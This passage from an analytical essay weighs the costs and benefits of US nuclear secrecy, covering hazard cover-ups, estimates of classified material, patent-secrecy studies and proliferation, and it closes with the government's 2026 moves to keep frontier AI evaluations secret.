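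This resembles a test that the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant thought an action affecting other people's rights was wrong if its principle could not be made public. The test allows some secrecy. Police cannot announce the date of a raid, for example, but they can publicly defend the rule that lets them keep it secret.

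The advisers' 1949 proposal came close to meeting Thompson's standard. It would have announced the policy and explained what the weapon would do, while keeping the ignition method secret. Truman's announcement met part of the standard, because people at least knew that the bomb was coming. But they had no say beforehand and could not review the advisers' reasons for about 25 years. The AEC did worse after Bravo. Everyone knew that it was testing bombs, but it withheld the extent of the fallout, which was more than a technical detail because it determined who might be harmed. The conduct Christensen described would also fail the standard, because no government could openly defend a rule that let it hide evidence to win a lawsuit.

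Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, raises a practical objection to Thompson and Gutmann. The executive branch usually judges how much can safely be said, and it is the same branch that citizens want to check. Officials can refuse to explain, or give explanations too general to be useful. The hydrogen bomb decision supports him, because the president was free to ignore a statement that cleared scientists had already worked out and considered safe.

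### Elected officials and the Joint Committee

Defenders of the system can reply that it included voters' representatives. Truman had won an election a year earlier, and Congress had created the Joint Committee to oversee the AEC. In a similar defense of intelligence agencies, the Hoover Institution argues that democracies routinely restrict information and participation in many areas of government.

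There was some democratic accountability for the hydrogen bomb decision, because McMahon had access to the advisers' report, pressed his own view on the president and could have opposed the decision. The committee was also useful on fallout. In 1957 it held long public hearings at which scientists disagreed openly about the risks.

But the committee was a weak check in 1949. Its chairman had only begun asking for classified information that year, and he wanted the bomb more than most of the AEC's commissioners did. In 1951, Roebke recounts, members complained that Defense Secretary George Marshall had refused to tell them the numbers, types and locations of the country's nuclear weapons. Without those figures, they could hardly judge whether the country needed a bigger bomb. They discussed hiring more guards for their vault in the hope of getting the figures.

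Sagar argues that secret oversight has a deeper weakness, which is that committee members are not allowed to warn the public. Alexander Hamilton had defended Congress as a safeguard because one honest member could always do so. Sagar writes that, in practice, democracies depend on leaks. Senator Johnson had not meant to start a debate, but his indiscretion did more to inform the public about the super than anything the Joint Committee had officially done.

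### Would open debate have changed the outcome?

Open debate would probably not have stopped the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet atomic test had frightened the country, and critics such as Bethe failed to reverse the decision once they could argue against it in public. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But a public discussion could have forced officials to explain why they rejected Fermi and Rabi's pledge. Proposing the pledge would have carried little risk, and it could have worked only if it was made public.

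Secrecy was not the only reason so few people made the decision. A 2010 review, published by the Carnegie Endowment, of the historian Garry Wills's work on the bomb and presidential power argues that Pearl Harbor and the rivalry with Moscow might have concentrated power in the White House anyway. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* attributes the problem to the weapons themselves and concludes that no nuclear strategy is sufficiently compatible with democratic control. If so, publishing more documents would have improved public debate without giving voters much more power over the outcome.

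Disclosure had a clearer effect on fallout policy. After 1955 nuclear testing became a subject of ordinary politics. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost, but the United States suspended testing in 1958 and signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Better relations with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis also made the treaty possible, but public fear of fallout was one of the main reasons governments wanted it, and people could not have campaigned against fallout without knowing about it.

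The ranchers needed information much sooner than that. Thompsett reported that one owner who had moved his animals away in February 1953, before the tests, saw none of the symptoms. That is a single herd, and the owner might have been lucky, but a warning would have let the others make the same choice. By the time Congress opened the files in 1979, nobody could examine the evidence again. The carcasses were gone when the first investigators arrived in June 1953, and the court's clerk disposed of the notes of the original trial, probably in the same year as the hearings. Thompsett and another of the first investigators died before the second trial.

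## How much is classified and what it costs science

The American government keeps far more secret than the lamb study the Utah ranchers needed or the few mercury reports the *Appalachian Observer* requested, but nobody knows how much. Researchers have to estimate the total from what they can observe, such as how often officials classify information or how much agencies spend protecting it. The harm to science is even harder to observe, and the best attempts to measure it use patents.

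### Galison's estimate

The best-known estimate of how much is classified comes from *Removing Knowledge* (2004) by Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard. He compared the volume of classified material with the Library of Congress, which he estimated held about 7.5 billion pages.

Galison first estimated how many pages officials classify each year. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small office in the National Archives that monitors classification, had collected figures from every agency. Its *2001 Annual Report* lists 33 million classification decisions for that year. Galison assumed ten pages per decision, an average from a DOE study, which gave 330 million newly classified pages a year, or about 8 billion over the 25 years since 1978. For earlier decades he had a firmer figure of 1.6 billion pages of historically valuable records, of which agencies had released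 1.1 billion.

Galison called the result very rough and said it would halve if the yearly number had risen steadily from zero. Two of his other inputs are also doubtful. A government commission estimated three pages per document in 1994, though he thought the DOE study had superseded that figure. ISOO has revised its count for 2001 down to 21 million decisions. The table shows how his total changes with these assumptions.

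| Assumption | Pages classified over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Galison's figures | 8.3 billion |
| Yearly number rose steadily from zero | 4.1 billion |
| ISOO's revised count for 2001 | 5.3 billion |
| Three pages per document | 2.5 billion |
| All three changes | 0.8 billion |

The total could also be too low, because it depends on agencies counting their decisions properly, and in 2001 they may have missed many electronic documents.

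Galison checked his estimate against spending. The government spent $5.5 billion on protecting classified information in 2001, and DOE spent about 30 cents a year to secure each document. He wrote that these figures also implied about 7.5 billion pages, but dividing $5.5 billion by 30 cents gives about 18 billion documents, or more than 180 billion pages at ten pages each. The method is also unsound. By Galison's figures, DOE had about 28 million classified documents, which at 30 cents each would cost only $8 million a year to secure. The 30 cents must therefore leave out most of what agencies spend on guards, clearances and secure computers, which the $5.5 billion included.

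Galison had weak evidence for his conclusion that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. His total of 8 billion classified pages is about the size of one Library of Congress. He based the ratio on two other comparisons. Agencies were adding about five times as many secret pages each year as Harvard's libraries were adding open ones, and four million people held clearances while the country had 500,000 college professors. The first comparison is unfair because libraries try not to buy the same book repeatedly, whereas a secret fact can appear in thousands of memos. The second is unfair because most people with clearances do not write research.

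Retellings have since made the estimate sound more certain. *Restricted Data*, a review of Wellerstein's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls it "a count" and says the secret documents could overflow every library in the world. Galison's work supports the more modest conclusion that the government probably holds billions of classified pages and creates them faster than it releases them.

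### What the official counts measure

Officials classify information in two ways. An original decision makes a new fact secret, and only a small number of authorised officials can make one. A derivative decision happens when somebody puts an existing secret into a new document, which must carry the same marking. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* records 58,501 original decisions and 49.4 million derivative ones that year, or about 845 derivative for every original.

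Original classification decisions fell from 351,150 in 2004 to 39,240 in 2016, while derivative decisions rose from 15 million to 55 million. The derivative count more than doubled between 2008 and 2009, which looks more like a change in counting than a real increase in secrecy. Officials may be creating fewer new secrets but repeating the old ones in far more emails and files.

The Federation of American Scientists (2017) cautioned against reading much into these numbers. They add up dozens of agency estimates based on inconsistent and sometimes unreliable samples, and give the same weight to a trivial technical detail as to a major policy secret. ISOO itself said the derivative estimates were increasingly difficult to verify.

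### The cost of keeping secrets

The government spent an estimated $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal year 2017, up from about $17 billion in 2016. Private contractors spent another $1.49 billion. The largest items were protecting classified computer systems ($6.59 billion) and security management, oversight and planning ($5.45 billion). Declassification received $103 million, about 0.6 per cent of the total. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) warned that underspending on declassification raises costs later, because agencies must keep protecting records they could have released.

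These totals are hard to compare over time. The CIA had long refused to publish its estimate, and the Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that other intelligence agencies began classifying theirs too in 2006. The federation wrote that nobody seriously believed rough cost estimates endangered national security. In its report on fiscal year 2017, ISOO also said it could not audit or reconstruct the figures agencies sent in.

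In September 2018 ISOO suspended the forms on which agencies reported their classification decisions and costs (Bradley, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, 2018). Its director, Mark Bradley, wanted to modernise the system first. The next annual report was 12 pages long, down from 69, and gave no spending figure, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). ISOO waived the forms again for 2020 and postponed their replacement until the following year.

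Cost figures are being collected again, but ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says they have varied too much from year to year to support reliable conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had really changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting. As of 2026, the 2017 total therefore seems to be the latest one for the whole government. Bradley had good reason to distrust the old statistics, but dropping them left the public with no way to see a trend.

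### The nuclear part

Official statistics contain little about nuclear secrecy in particular. ISOO counts the classification decisions that officials make under executive orders, so its figures largely miss Restricted Data, which is classified without such a decision. Published spending totals are broken down by activity, such as physical security, so they do not show what nuclear secrets cost.

The best figure for classified documents comes from a 1995 National Research Council study, done with DOE and cited by Galison, which estimated that the department had 280 million classified pages. That was ten times an estimate from only a few years earlier. The study calculated that DOE's reviewers would need 9,000 years to read them all. That is about 31,000 pages a year for the whole department, so the 9,000-year figure mainly shows how few reviewers DOE had.

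If Galison's range of 4 to 8 billion classified pages is roughly right, DOE held between 3 and 7 per cent of them. The nuclear share is somewhat larger, because the armed forces also hold documents on nuclear weapons, but most classified pages clearly concern other subjects.

Nuclear secrets probably do more harm to science than their share of classified documents suggests. Galison writes that classifiers distinguish between subjective and objective secrets. A subjective secret, such as the time of a parachute drop, is short, arbitrary and soon worthless. An objective secret is a fact about nature or technology that anyone with enough skill and equipment could find out. Only the second kind deprives scientists of knowledge they could use. In 1950, American researchers were allowed to say that a neutron striking uranium-233 might produce a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. Physicists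 elsewhere who needed the number had to measure it themselves.

### The Moynihan commission

In 1994 Congress set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. It was the first such body Congress had created in four decades, and it reported in 1997. The Moynihan Commission doubted that the system protected real secrets effectively or gave the public adequate access to information. Its members thought both faults came from classifying too much, which leads people to stop taking the markings seriously. In the words of the commission's *Chairman’s Foreword*, "unless secrecy is reduced, it cannot be protected."

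The foreword quotes Senator John Kerry, who served on a committee that read thousands of secret documents about missing soldiers and prisoners of war. He thought no more than a couple of hundred pages should still be classified, and that agencies had often used secrecy to hide politically embarrassing information. Many of the documents were decades old, so they would be a poor sample of what officials classified in the 1990s.

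Later figures also suggest that agencies keep too much secret. In 2017 an appeals panel drawn from several agencies fully upheld the original agency's decision for only 7 per cent of the documents it reviewed, according to Unredacted. When employees with clearances formally challenged a classification that year, their own agencies upheld it 88 per cent of the time. The gap is so wide that it probably reflects who was judging as well as the age of the documents, since outsiders usually appeal over old records and employees challenge current ones. The six largest intelligence agencies together received only three challenges from their staff.

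The commission's main recommendation was a law to govern classification, which presidents had always controlled by executive order. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, information would stay secret for ten years unless an agency justified a longer period, and agencies would have to release it after thirty years unless they could demonstrate that disclosure would cause harm. The commission's congressional members introduced a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but it did not become law.

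The government eventually created the national declassification centre that the commission had proposed. But in Unredacted's *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today* (2016), Blanton told Congress that the government had never carried out most of the commission's recommendations. In its report on 2025, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing records, was still evaluating "opportunities for structural reform". A law might have helped, but Restricted Data has had its own statute since 1946 and has no automatic expiry date.

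### What patents reveal

Patents are useful for measuring the effect of secrecy because they record who invented what and when, and because later patents cite earlier ones, so researchers can trace how far an idea spread. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and it usually lifts the order eventually. Economists can then compare inventions that were hidden for a time with similar ones that were not.

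*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, examines the effects of patent secrecy during the Second World War. The patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders halted the applications and barred the inventors from disclosing their work or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all of them at the end of the war. Gross found that affected companies shifted their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders, until at least 1960. The secrecy also made it harder for companies to sell products based on the inventions and for other inventors to build on them.

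Gross also found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended, but they were still hurting companies fifteen years after the war.

In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2024), the economists Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri compared inventions that had been under secrecy orders, issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, with similar inventions that had not. They measured how much later work followed from each by counting citations and comparing the wording of later patents, which can pick up related inventions that do not cite the original. Secret inventions led to far fewer later ones, and the gap remained after the government lifted the orders. The economists suggest that a generation of inventions may have been lost.

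Officials picked inventions with military uses, and demand for some of those fell sharply in 1945, which could by itself have made companies change fields. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because officials may have seen something in an invention that its patent does not show. The studies also cannot include inventions that are still secret, which may be the most important ones. Patents may also have fallen more than research did, because a company that had received one secrecy order might have kept its next invention as a trade secret. Both studies give good evidence that secrecy reduced later invention, but neither shows how much research the country lost overall.

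### From patents to nuclear research

The patent results probably apply best to private companies on the edges of the nuclear field. DOE's secrecy orders on private patent applications closely resemble the cases the economists studied. The companies in Gross's study left fields where the government had imposed secrecy on them, and in the 1960s American companies that wanted to work on gas centrifuges could not enter the field.

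The patent studies may overstate the loss for weapons research. Most nuclear research took place in government laboratories, where the government paid for the work whether or not anyone could sell the result. Cleared scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos could also read one another's reports, so ideas could still spread inside the classified system.

Estimates based on wartime patent secrecy may understate the harm to science from nuclear classification. That classification covered whole subjects for decades, including basic measurements that nobody could patent, whereas a wartime secrecy order covered one invention for a few years. Scientists in allied countries spent years repeating secret American work on laser fusion, and counting missing patent citations would not capture that effort.

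Comparing fields before and after declassification would be a better guide. Galison mentions a 1970 study in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, argued that the United States would gain from releasing more information even if the Soviet Union released nothing in return. His examples are microwave electronics, computers, transistors and nuclear reactors, fields the United States led after it decided to do the research openly. These examples are weak evidence for the effect of openness alone. When the AEC opened civilian reactor technology in 1955, Congress had just let private companies own reactors, and other countries were still rebuilding after the war.

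### Costs nobody has measured

No study seems to have measured what secrecy does to scientific careers. A physicist who spends twenty years on classified work may have few publications to show a university, and colleagues elsewhere cannot judge their best work. Some of these scientists would have chosen the work anyway for its salary, equipment or purpose. Galison notes that the researchers national laboratories hope to recruit from leading universities want to publish and to meet people with other ideas, so the laboratories probably lose some candidates. An economist could compare the careers of similar graduates who took secret and open jobs, but the secret work would be missing from the record.

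The effect of secrecy on training is just as unclear. Universities normally expect a doctoral thesis to be public, so classified subjects are hard to teach and recruit for. A field can then depend on a few laboratories that train their own staff, and researchers who might have joined from other subjects never learn enough to be interested.

Uncaught errors may be the most expensive result of nuclear secrecy. Galison argues that two secret nuclear projects rested on bad scientific assumptions and could not have survived open review by international experts. One was a reactor-powered aircraft, and the other was an X-ray laser, a weapon that would have used a nuclear explosion to generate its beams. He writes that these and other failed secret projects cost billions of dollars.

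He may be right, but open projects also run over budget and fail, and politicians sometimes keep paying for them after experts have objected in public. To measure how much difference secrecy makes, researchers would have to compare the failure rates of similar secret and open projects. But the records of the secret ones are often still classified, and most people cleared to read them work for the agencies that ran the projects.

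## What the secrecy delayed, set against what it cost

The benefits of nuclear secrecy are at least as hard to measure as its harms, because a government that dropped a bomb project for lack of information would have had little reason to record why. Historians have better evidence about countries that stole the information or managed without it.

### How much the spies helped

The Soviet Union obtained much of what Groves had tried to protect. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos but never caught a spy there. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used the American plutonium design because Soviet scientists were under pressure to work quickly. Spies also warned the scientists of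 a problem with plutonium that they could not have found themselves because they had no samples to test.

The Federation of American Scientists has cited estimates that the spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. A writer in The New York Review of Books thought the spies' data on plutonium metal alone must have saved months of trial and error, but noted that people disagree about how much the spying helped overall.

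Holloway's account suggests that a shortage of materials delayed the Soviet programme more than a lack of information did. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, had originally promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would get enough uranium, and it found large deposits in East Germany only in 1946. The programme's first plutonium reactor had to close for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, many of them as miners.

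The Soviet Union first produced highly enriched uranium in 1951. Holloway says that if it had done so earlier, its first bomb would have been the simpler uranium type. So even without a working plutonium design, Soviet scientists might have tested a uranium bomb within a few years of 1949. This roughly supports the two-year estimate, though the first batches of uranium may have been too small for a weapon, and spies may have helped with enrichment too.

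Stolen information can also go unused. A British report of July 1941, which found that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow that October, while the German army was advancing on the city. Nobody acted on it, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap.

### Designing a bomb without the secrets

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they write, later generations would partly have to reinvent the weapon. A country that steals documents is in a similar position, because it gets the drawings without the people who know how to use them. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, classifying documents protects less than officials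 assumed, and controlling who trains foreign engineers matters more.

Britain's experience fits this argument. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the 1946 Act cut Britain off from American data, so it continued alone and tested a plutonium bomb in 1952. The Act may have delayed Britain, an American ally, but British scientists could still use what they had learned at Los Alamos during the war.

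In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested how well secrecy protected bomb design. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, it wanted to see whether "a few capable physicists" with no weapons experience could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The laboratory began with two recent PhDs and replaced one who left. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* reports that the three, working part-time, reached a workable design in about three years.

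The experiment suggests that keeping the design of a basic atomic bomb secret would delay a capable country by three years at most. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a government can have physicists work on the design while it builds the plants that make the fuel. But the experiment produced only a design on paper, and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. The physicists had also trained at American universities, and their result provides little evidence about the hydrogen bomb.

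### Centrifuges without foreign help

Enriching uranium or making plutonium is the hardest part of building a bomb. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic one without foreign help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says in the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty did so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a slightly different count, fourteen of twenty-one programmes.

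Kemp told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The secrecy that four governments agreed on in 1960 could therefore have slowed the spread of centrifuges somewhat in its first decade or two. But it came too late to cover Zippe's report of that year. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, later said he had obtained a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

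Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the centrifuge plans stolen by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, slowed Pakistan down. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up a simpler design to use them. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, against an average of two for countries that developed a simple one themselves. If so, the theft is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks, even though the technology later spread beyond Pakistan. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace it from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

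That comparison is not quite fair, because Khan's machine was more complicated than the simple ones and Pakistan had less industry than some of the other countries. Pakistan also eventually got its bomb. Still, the case shows that a stolen secret can lead a country to choose a design it is poorly equipped to build.

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. According to Jenkins, he thinks they make the work harder by forcing countries to develop the technology and solve its problems themselves. They also help keep better centrifuges out of reach, and they added to the internal weaknesses of Libya's programme and possibly Iraq's. But these controls cover equipment and materials as well as information, so secrecy accounts for only part of any delay. In 1954, for example, American occupation authorities stopped Brazil from buying centrifuges from a West German firm, as the National Security Archive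 recounts.

### Where secrecy probably bought time

The most convincing example comes from the Second World War. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a uranium bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tons. A government committee confirmed that a bomb was feasible, and Britain decided to build one. Holloway notes that the committee's report reached the United States openly and the Soviet Union through a spy, but never reached Germany.

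In 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed to build a bomb. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the scientists were not serious. A physicist who had read the British report could have asked for far more. At the end of the war, the Allies interned German scientists and secretly recorded them. In those recordings, Heisenberg at first doubted the news of Hiroshima and was unclear about how much material a bomb required.

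Together with the withheld graphite measurements, this is good but not conclusive evidence that secrecy helped keep Germany from a serious attempt. Holloway says the German effort was fragmented and Heisenberg may not have been eager. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* reports Wellerstein as saying that Germany did not think a bomb was feasible during the war. Peierls had also published his basic method openly, and two Soviet physicists used it to make a similar estimate before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In any case, the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, which was that a bomb could work.

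Secrecy plausibly also delayed the spread of the hydrogen bomb, which Bethe thought contained a real secret. But most countries never tried to build one, so the small number that succeeded reflects motives and money as much as secrecy.

The value of any delay depends on what governments do with it. Holloway found that the United States and the Soviet Union did not discuss the substance of the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of United Nations talks in June 1946, and those talks failed. The time gained through secrecy in the 1960s may have been more useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, before centrifuges became easy to build. Jenkins counted only nine members known or suspected to have begun secret nuclear work after joining, and wrote that all but two had given it up well short of a weapon. Even a few years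 of delay might have mattered a good deal if secrecy kept centrifuges scarce while countries were deciding whether to join, but nobody has shown that it did.

### A simple model of when to release a secret

A small model, with invented numbers, can show how these considerations fit together. Suppose a secret is worth b in its first year because rivals lack it. As others rediscover it, its value falls at a rate r, so after t years it is worth b·e^(−rt). Keeping it costs c every year, for example in slower research. Officials should release it once its yearly value has fallen to its yearly cost. Setting b·e^(−rt) equal to c gives:

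t = ln(b/c) / r

If the benefit starts at ten times the cost and r is 0.2 a year, the answer is about 11.5 years. The table gives the number of years for other values.

| Starting benefit ÷ yearly cost | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 23.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 13.8 |

Doubling the rediscovery rate, r, halves the time a secret is worth keeping. Doubling the starting benefit adds only 3.5 years when r is 0.2. If the cost exceeds the benefit from the start, officials should never have kept the secret. Plutonium at Paducah stayed hidden for 46 years. With r at 0.2, that would be justified only if the secret's starting benefit was about 10,000 times its yearly cost.

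The model's biggest weakness is that nobody knows how much a given secret reduces the chance of another nuclear state, which could be a very large harm. If that harm were $1 trillion, a secret that lowered the yearly chance by one in 10,000 would be worth $100 million a year, while one that lowered it by one in a million would be worth $1 million. No evidence could distinguish those two probabilities, but the choice between them moves the release date by 23 years when r is 0.2.

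A secret also rarely loses its value smoothly. A leak can destroy that value in a day, or the secret can stay valuable against a small country long after the great powers have worked it out. Strauss's point that a release cannot be undone is another reason to wait when officials are unsure of r.

Other considerations favour earlier release. The harm from secrecy may grow as researchers miss more chances to build on hidden work. If it grows by 5 per cent a year, the 11.5 years fall to 9.2. When the secret concerns a hazard, much of the harm comes at the start. For example, a warning about radioactive iodine in milk is useful only for the first couple of months.

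The harm also adds up across secrets. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the "incredibly swollen collection" of them has cut nuclear policy off from ordinary debate. An official who applied the model to one fact at a time would find almost no harm in keeping each one secret, and so would release almost nothing.

### The cases compared

The model treats a secret as a single thing, but many files in these cases held several kinds of information. The table sorts the cases by what officials withheld. Its entries on delay are judgements, not measurements.

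| What officials withheld | Likely delay to rivals | Main cost | Could officials have separated them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design detail** | | | |
| Hydrogen bomb principle (*Progressive* case) | Unknown for small states; six months for one article | Censorship, legal bills, official confirmation of the design | Partly, by negotiating cuts |
| Centrifuge improvements, from 1960 | Perhaps three years in the 1960s | American companies shut out for about a decade | Partly, by clearing their engineers |
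| Laser fusion targets, to 1993 | Some at first, little by 1990 | Duplicated work and weaker checking | Partly, as in the 1972 release |
| SILEX laser enrichment, from 2001 | Unknown | No independent check of proliferation risk | Hardly, because critics needed the details |
| **Basic science** | | | |
| Graphite measurements, 1940 | Possibly years for Germany | Late publication | No need, because the cost was small |
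| Controlled fusion, to 1958 | Very little | Research closed to uncleared scientists | Yes, by earlier release |
| **Hazards** | | | |
| Chain reaction risk at Oak Ridge | None from keeping staff ignorant | Risk of a fatal accident | Yes, as the Army eventually did |
| Plutonium injections and bone collection | None apparent | Patients and families deceived | Yes |
| Iodine from Hanford | Some, from hiding the Green Run's purpose | Neighbours unwarned | Mostly, with a general warning |
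| Mercury at Oak Ridge | Some in the 1950s, from hiding the total used | Families kept eating contaminated fish | Yes, by withholding only the total |
| Fernald dust and Rocky Flats waste | Almost none | Polluted wells and creeks, late inspections | Yes |
| Plutonium at Paducah | Little | Workers without proper protection | Yes |
| Mayak explosion | Almost none | Engineers elsewhere unwarned | Yes |
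| Soviet reactor flaws | None | Operators ignorant of the danger | Yes |
| **Policy decisions** | | | |
| Hydrogen bomb debate, 1949–1950 | Very little | No public argument about a pledge | Yes, as the advisers proposed |
| Extent of Bravo's fallout | Little | Nearly a year of uninformed civil defence | Yes |
| Lamb study in the Utah sheep case | None | Ranchers argued without key evidence | Yes |

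Controlled fusion, which aims at a steady reaction for power, is the clearest case of basic science kept secret for almost no gain. A physicist recalled in Inference, a review journal, that he could not attend a seminar on it until he had a clearance. When governments opened the subject and scientists compared results in Geneva, the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way round.

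Secrets about design and production caused most of the delay, while secrets about hazards caused the worst harm. A few hazard secrets overlapped with military ones, such as the contamination figures for the Columbia River and the amount of mercury at Y-12. Officials could have withheld the figures and still told people what to avoid, though outside scientists would have lacked the data to check the advice.

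When critics need the secret information itself, as with SILEX, the best option may be to have outsiders with clearances check it, as GAO's staff did for the Green Run. The public then has to trust the people with clearances, which is easier when they do not work for the agency they are checking.

The table probably understates how much design secrecy delayed rivals. Harm to patients and neighbours left medical files, lawsuits and polluted creeks, but a foreign engineer who gave up for lack of a drawing left no record that an American historian could request. This bias matters much less for secrecy about hazards, because a rival could have learned very little about building a bomb from a warning about contaminated fish.

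## What the nuclear record suggests for secrecy about AI

The US government began extending classification to artificial intelligence in June 2026. By then the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models, could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and officials saw them as a security risk as well as an asset. Private companies build these models and sell them to the public, so secrecy about their dangers affects far more people than secrecy about a weapons plant did.

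### The classified test

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

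The order also asked for an unclassified, voluntary framework. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order ruled out a compulsory licence. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

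On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went beyond requests and sent the AI company Anthropic a directive based on export controls. According to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, Anthropic suspended public access to two of its models worldwide within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The Commerce Department also has a small centre that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Congress began asking about the lack of reports in August. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards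 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The AEC's record favours the critics, because the agency was well funded and had access to presidents, yet it still hid hazards when publicity threatened its programme.

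### The framework nobody outside could read

On 3 August a White House official said the AI framework was complete but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quoted the official as saying that although such things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House reviewed the framework with AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left researchers and allied governments without them.

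Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, added that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" and wanted companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say which companies had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive".

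The White House has given little public explanation for the secrecy, though TechRadar reported its argument that some parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret. A Semafor columnist argued more fully that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyberattack and defence capabilities, which any government would want to keep private. If reviewers find that a model can break into a common kind of system, they can warn its owners before criminals get the model. The columnist also observed that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and he suspected that the framework did not yet contain much worth hiding.

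The critics came from across the political spectrum. Forlini's *Fortune* article, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In September, more than two dozen groups from left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

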